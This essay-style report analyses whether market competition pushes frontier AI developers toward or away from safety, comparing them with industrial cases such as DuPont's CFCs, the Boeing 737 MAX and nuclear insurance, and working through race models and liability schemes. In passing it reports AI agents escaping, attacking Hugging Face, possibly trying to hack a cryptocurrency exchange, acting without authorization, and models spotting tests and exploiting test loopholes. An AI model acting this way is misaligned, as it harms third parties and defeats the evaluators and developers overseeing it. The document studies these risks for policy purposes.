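Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could settle some of the doubts about Anthropic's delay by finding out whether the company had really scheduled a run for November and whether the transferred staff now do safety work. METR used internal data and interviews to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which was an unflattering result for a company that was calling for a slowdown.

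Outside researchers without such access can still find evidence of possible incidents. The week OpenAI published its report on the September escape, Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about Transluce's claim.

The evaluators cannot order a company to stop. They work under voluntary agreements with the companies, and OpenAI's agreements define what each evaluator may examine. In September Amodei called on governments to require other developers to give evaluators the same access Anthropic does, which would make it harder for a company to withdraw just before an embarrassing report.

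## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI developers?

The industrial cases are useful for AI only where similar conditions hold. Johnson & Johnson won back its customers because the whole country knew about the poisoned capsules and a recall removed them. If an AI model quietly helped someone break into hospital networks, the public would not know about it and a recall would not remove the model. The table lists eight conditions that affected how firms behaved and, for each, the precedent closest to frontier AI.

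| Condition | Closest precedent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Can buyers see the safety difference? | Takata's airbag inflators, which drivers could not judge | GM had a warning and engineers who could check it, but AI developers can't fully check their own models |
| Whom does a failure hurt? | CFCs, which harmed people who never bought them | The worst AI failures would also hurt the developer's own staff and owners |
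| How soon does harm show? | Deep oil wells, where a blowout comes quickly | Some AI harms may appear only after long use or in more capable models |
| Is there a safe substitute? | CFCs in 1986, when DuPont had candidates but no product | Chemists could check a refrigerant for chlorine, but nobody has so clear a test for a safe model |
| Can a regulator stop a release? | American meatpacking from 1891 to 1906, when many packers could choose whether to have inspectors | Meat inspectors could condemn a carcass, but AI evaluators can't block a model |
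| Can anyone make the firm pay? | Nuclear operators, who share the cost of a large accident | AI developers have no shared fund, and the harm could be far larger |
| How long is the lead? | Boeing and Airbus in 2011 | Airbus was years ahead, while AI leads last months |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | The 737 MAX, which regulators could ground | Nobody can ground a model once a thief has copied it |

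### Safety that customers notice

A 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, describes several ways a developer pays for safety. Testing and research take money and time, and the delay may let a rival get to market first. A restricted product may perform worse, like a self-driving car with a speed limit. A company may also have to give up a profitable product, such as facial recognition that could undermine civil liberties. The decision rule counts all of these towards C or D, so they look alike. Kinds of AI safety differ mainly in B, because customers will pay for some but not others.

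*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If a chatbot invents a company policy, the business that uses the chatbot suffers. Customers notice frequent mistakes of this kind and are slow to trust unreliable models with important work, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Trout therefore expects competition to produce considerable investment in this kind of safety.

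The closest precedent is English hospital care after 2006, when patients could compare hospitals and competition probably improved some treatments. The comparison is weaker on price, because the government fixed what hospitals were paid, while AI customers can accept more mistakes in return for a cheaper model.

Making a model reliable also overlaps with keeping it under control. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more likely to act without authorization. Few businesses want an agent that does this, so customers would pay for some of the work that also protects people who aren't customers.

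Aviation is the most hopeful precedent. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether competition was making the industry adopt AI carelessly. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt interviewed practitioners and found a gentle race to the top. Companies first used automation to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, and were much slower to hand over control of the aircraft. Military aviation was even more cautious. The industry was also reluctant to compete on safety in its advertising. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

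Hunt's findings came after the 737 MAX crashes, which gave companies a reason for caution by showing how much a failure could cost. But Boeing had added MCAS, automation that could take control from the pilots, under pressure from Airbus. MCAS was ordinary software rather than AI, so it doesn't contradict what Hunt found about AI, but it shows that aviation's caution could fail.

The race to the top also depended on rules. In Fortune (2020), Hunt argued that a hands-off approach might help innovation on the internet but could hold it back in aviation. Gupta reports that aviation companies were reluctant to deploy AI commercially until standards existed. The same controls will apply to an airline that uses a frontier model, but not to the model's developer.

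The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. Slow adoption gives customers time to find faults before they rely on a model. It does less to protect outsiders. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer had adopted them.

### Safety that customers cannot see or do not want

Protection against misuse resembles the New York emissions tests, because the customer bears the inconvenience while other people get most of the benefit. A classifier that blocks requests for help with hacking will sometimes block legitimate security work too. B can therefore be negative, and a rival may attract customers by using looser filters.

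But harm is much easier to trace to an AI developer than it was to a garage. Nobody could tell which garage's inspection had led to a cough, whereas investigators may well find out which model helped with a famous cyberattack. That gives a developer some reason to pay for safety even when its customers would rather it didn't.

Buyers can't easily judge protection against loss of control either, and even the developer may not know how well it works. Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation assumes that a firm knows whether it is selling the good version or the cheap one. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. Askell and colleagues point out that an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if customers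 would pay for more.

Trout argues that developers neglect rare, catastrophic risks, and cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70% wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, that share hardly changed, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that the experts thought catastrophic risks were especially neglected. This is fairly weak evidence, since the survey measured opinions rather than spending and predates the staff transfers that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

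Developers also appear to have paid for this kind of safety when no law required it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. DuPont had a similar warning about PFOA in 1981 and protected its workers, but told nobody outside the company. One likely reason for the difference is that AI developers had already published policies that outsiders could check their behaviour against.

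### When the harm shows and whether anyone can undo it

Pollution was cheap for DuPont because the largest payments came 21 and 33 years after the 1984 meeting. The delay may be much shorter for AI developers. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face in the same month that its agents escaped. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss one year away is still worth 91% of its face value, so managers who ignore a danger of this kind probably think it is unlikely rather than distant.

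Boeing is a better guide than DuPont to how an AI company that seems careful might go wrong. An AI developer that has released many models without a disaster could come to think that a disaster is nearly impossible, as Boeing's managers seem to have done.

The harm from a bad model may also be impossible to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, much as regulators grounded the 737 MAX. It can't switch off stolen copies, just as DuPont could not collect the CFCs already in the air. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release of a risky AI system and assumes that a company can withdraw it if it proves unsafe, so its results are more relevant to faulty chatbots than to stolen weights or agents that have copied themselves elsewhere.

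*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes, which may affect around a tenth of humanity but allow an eventual recovery, from existential disasters, from which humanity could not recover. The industrial precedents are least useful for existential disasters, because nobody could learn from one and build better safeguards afterwards. Nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island, drug makers sealed their packages after the Tylenol deaths, and Boeing connected the second sensor after two crashes. In each case, the industry improved because it had survived a failure serious enough to alarm it.

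The Hugging Face attack may be the closest thing AI has had to Three Mile Island. It did limited damage but frightened companies into changing what they did. After Three Mile Island, however, nuclear operators set up a permanent inspector for the whole industry, while AI developers have so far made separate agreements with evaluators of their choice.

### Is there a safe substitute?

DuPont could accept a treaty in 1986 partly because it knew of chemicals that might replace CFCs at a price most customers could afford. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the equivalent burden in their field, which is the extra money, delay or lost performance involved in building a system that reliably does what its developers and users intend.

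Nobody knows how large the alignment tax will be for the most capable systems. Companies have improved existing training methods many times, but Trout notes that many experts doubt that further improvements will be enough as AI becomes more capable. Some want systems that are safe by design or can be mathematically proven safe, which would require breakthroughs. For now, the closest thing to a safe substitute is an older, weaker model that people have already used for months. It is adequate for many tasks, but not for the ones that make a new model valuable.

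The CFC case still gives some reason for optimism, because patents on substitutes at least doubled after the Montreal Protocol. Limits on AI might produce a similar increase in safety research. But inventors of refrigerants knew what they were looking for and could patent it. Safety research is harder to profit from, because it costs a lot upfront and competitors can copy the results. Trout therefore expects companies to do too little of it. Anthropic's "Race to the Top" depends on rivals copying its methods, which is good for the public but reduces what Anthropic can earn from developing them.

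### Who can stop a release?

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They argue that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the "bottom" to a level people generally accept. A drug company that skips trials cannot legally sell the drug. This makes D close to zero in the decision rule, because rivals can't gain by going without the safeguard.

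American AI developers don't need approval before they release a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of these practices by law. Evaluators embedded in AI companies can see more than a government inspector could in 2025, but they are there at the companies' invitation. A company that admits them takes the same kind of risk as a meatpacker that accepted inspectors before 1906, because the evaluators may publish something embarrassing about it while its rivals admit no one.

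A regulator with the legal power to stop a product may not use it well. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but Boeing was largely checking its own work. An AI regulator might depend even more on the companies, because few outsiders understand the newest models. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules might push development elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

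### Can anyone make the developer pay?

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Trout asked which AI developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid it, but many start-ups would have gone bankrupt. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money. Anthropic has since gone public, which makes it much less likely that a $20 billion bill would bankrupt it.

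The largest harms from AI could be many times bigger than $20 billion of insurance would cover. That amount is a third of what BP paid for one oil spill. Amodei estimated that a swarm of agents that takes over the internet could cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and at $200 billion the insurance would cover a tenth. If a disaster killed most people, no payment would be possible because nobody would be left to sue.

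Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main problem and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. Trout's gut answer is no, because both men are in a race they believe will decide humanity's future. Start-ups also face a more immediate threat than lawsuits, because investors may abandon them if they fall behind. This is a guess about psychology, though it fits Boeing and Fannie Mae. Both could have paid for more safety but worried more about losing customers.

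Choi and colleagues show that making a developer liable for all the harm its product causes can be too strict, because the developer keeps only part of the product's benefit and customers get the rest. If customers gain 3 for every 1 the company earns, a monopolist liable for all the harm would wait too long before releasing a useful product. In their model, it releases at the right time if it pays for a quarter of the harm. This works only for a monopolist, because competing companies may still release too early to gain an advantage over each other.

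Insurance could make developers pay some of the cost of a future disaster now, since riskier companies would pay higher premiums. Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The insurer would have no stake in which developer won the race, and it could inspect them all and refuse to cover a reckless one. Since every major developer would have to buy the policy, careful companies would not lose customers by paying for it.

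In the nuclear industry, a mutual insurer uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. The industry's history also shows that shared liability does little by itself. From 1975, American operators had to help pay for one another's accidents, but the money was due only after an accident, and they didn't create the mutual or INPO until after Three Mile Island.

The proposal warrants caution. Three Mile Island happened even though the operators already had liability insurance. Trout acknowledges that insurers can also reduce claims by helping clients hide evidence. Nobody has the accident records needed to price an AI catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal would probably make developers give more attention to disasters costing $1 billion to $20 billion. It would do less about larger ones, except where the same precautions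 prevent both.

If AI becomes essential to the economy or to defence, governments might also rescue a developer after a disaster, as the US government rescued Fannie Mae. A company that expects a rescue has less to lose. Trout thinks this danger is growing, but notes that an accident could instead provoke harsh regulation.

### How much safety does a lead buy?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models an AI race as a simple game. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. A team that goes from full precautions to none therefore gains one point.

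Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ points. The second team can win only by cutting its precautions to just below s − Δ. That gives it a chance of about s − Δ of a successful AI, which is worth 1 to the winner. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with chance s, which is worth 1 − e to the second team. Here e measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The second team has no reason to undercut the leader if

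s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, so s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore take precautions of up to Δ / e, or full precautions if that is 1 or more. This makes Bostrom's idea of slack precise. For example, suppose full precautions would delay a developer by a year and it is three months ahead, so Δ is 0.25. At e = 1 it would choose precautions of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If full precautions took only six weeks, the same lead would be about twice what it needed. The length of a lead therefore means little without knowing how long full precautions would take, and nobody knows that for advanced AI.

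The paper's formulas also show how the number of teams and the information they have affect the danger. The table applies these formulas to a race in which the best possible team could lead the worst by two points.

| Teams | How much they mind losing (e) | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
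| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the top two are likely to be closer together. Knowing rivals' capabilities also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. But if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

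The most useful result is the direction of each effect. The percentages aren't forecasts, and they are probably too high because the model assumes that the teams race only once, nobody regulates them, and customers never see an unsafe product.

The Armstrong model's finding that information about rivals can increase risk is awkward for people who want more openness. When METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, rivals learned more about how fast they would have to move. But *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that such information can also reduce risk, because countries may discover that they are far apart in the race. Evaluators could also publish what a company does about safety without revealing how capable its next model is. The Armstrong model doesn't include information about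 safety practices, which a careful company needs before it trusts a rival to be careful too.

Newer models add reasons why a company might join a race it fears. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them.

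For example, suppose (with made-up numbers) that building AGI has a 60% chance of ending in disaster, in which case every firm loses 200. Otherwise, the winner earns 100. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects to lose 120. If it joins and is as likely to win as its rival, it expects to lose only 100. The firm would do best if nobody built AGI, but it still joins, and would do so even if its entry raised the chance of disaster to 67%.

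An AI developer that leaves the race remains exposed to the worst mistakes of those that stay. None of the industrial firms was in this position. DuPont could limit its future liability for PFOA by giving it up, and Fannie Mae could avoid most losses on risky loans by not buying them. Nuclear operators come closest, since one company's accident hurt them all, though it could not have been fatal to all of them.

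Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago Harris (2026) that the pressure to keep up with competitors may explain why AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions. Common rules would relieve that pressure, so their calls can be both sincere and self-interested, as DuPont's support for a treaty was. In the model, giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI but reduces the risk only when there are few enough firms.

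In Choi and colleagues' less pessimistic model of competition, companies sometimes release too late rather than too early, because a company that waits can learn from what happens to a rival's product. Racing is most likely when being first brings a large advantage and the companies use similar technology. For a given advantage, it is also more likely when the danger looks modest than when it looks severe.

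A safe lead might also last longer in some races than in others. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a race with no finish line, and that in such races one firm tends to pull away and then has less reason to trade safety for speed. Reputation can encourage safety in such a race, but if AI improves so quickly that one developer can win outright, customers and courts may not have time to react.

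### Are AI developers a different kind of firm?

Many people who founded or run AI companies say that safety is a main reason for their work. Chemical and aircraft companies rarely made such a strong claim. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but this is a worst-case assumption that they do not believe. They argue that other motives nearly always push companies to develop AI more carefully, and warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them so.

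In the race model, good motives can make a founder less careful. A founder who sincerely fears that a careless or authoritarian rival's success would be terrible for humanity has a high e, and at the same lead, a team with e = 1 takes half the precautions of a team with e = 0.5. Companies that want only money might mind losing less, which would give them a lower e.

Well-intentioned developers can also make mistakes, and a mistake becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 23%. Trout adds that the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. The same problem arose in industry when GM bought its airbags from the supplier least worried about ammonium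 nitrate.

Unusual governance could protect a safety motive from investors. OpenAI's early structure gave control to the board of a non-profit, and in November 2023 that board removed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The employees could make that threat because California does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Whether or not the board was right, the episode shows that legal control of an AI company gives a board little power if the staff will not accept it. Staff can also press for more safety, as Amodei's account of recruitment suggests.

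The closest industrial precedent is Fannie Mae, which gave up its lending standards under pressure despite its government charter. Governance may still matter when the two sides of the decision rule are nearly equal. A board that values safety for its own sake adds to the right-hand side, which can change the result, but a large enough D will outweigh that addition.

So far the developers' behaviour fits the profit calculation fairly well. It easily explains Google's release of Bard and OpenAI's training pauses. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is harder to explain, since no incident forced it, but the delay probably cost so little that a modest concern for safety could have been enough to motivate it.

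### What if governments are racing too?

The industrial firms competed mostly with other firms, but AI developers also have the backing of governments, particularly in the United States and China, that see AI as a source of military and economic power. A government that fears losing to a rival may not want its own companies to slow down. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" for this reason.

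The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the argument that an arms race makes slowing down impossible. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Suppose a country gets 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If racing alone is worth 4, it should always race. But if racing alone also brings a serious danger of losing control of the technology, it might be worth only 2. Then each country does best to slow down if the other does, so the problem is whether they can trust each other. Which game governments are playing depends on how dangerous they believe AI is, and they disagree about that. The American public seems more worried. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in the post, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

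The Montreal Protocol is the obvious precedent for an agreement, but CFCs had little military value and officials could count the tonnes each country produced. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Separating them would be difficult because the same model can find software flaws for a hospital or an army.

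The Trump administration's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 suggests that strategic rivalry does not always push governments to favour speed. Later cyberattacks that affected government websites gave officials another reason to want control over what their own country's companies release.
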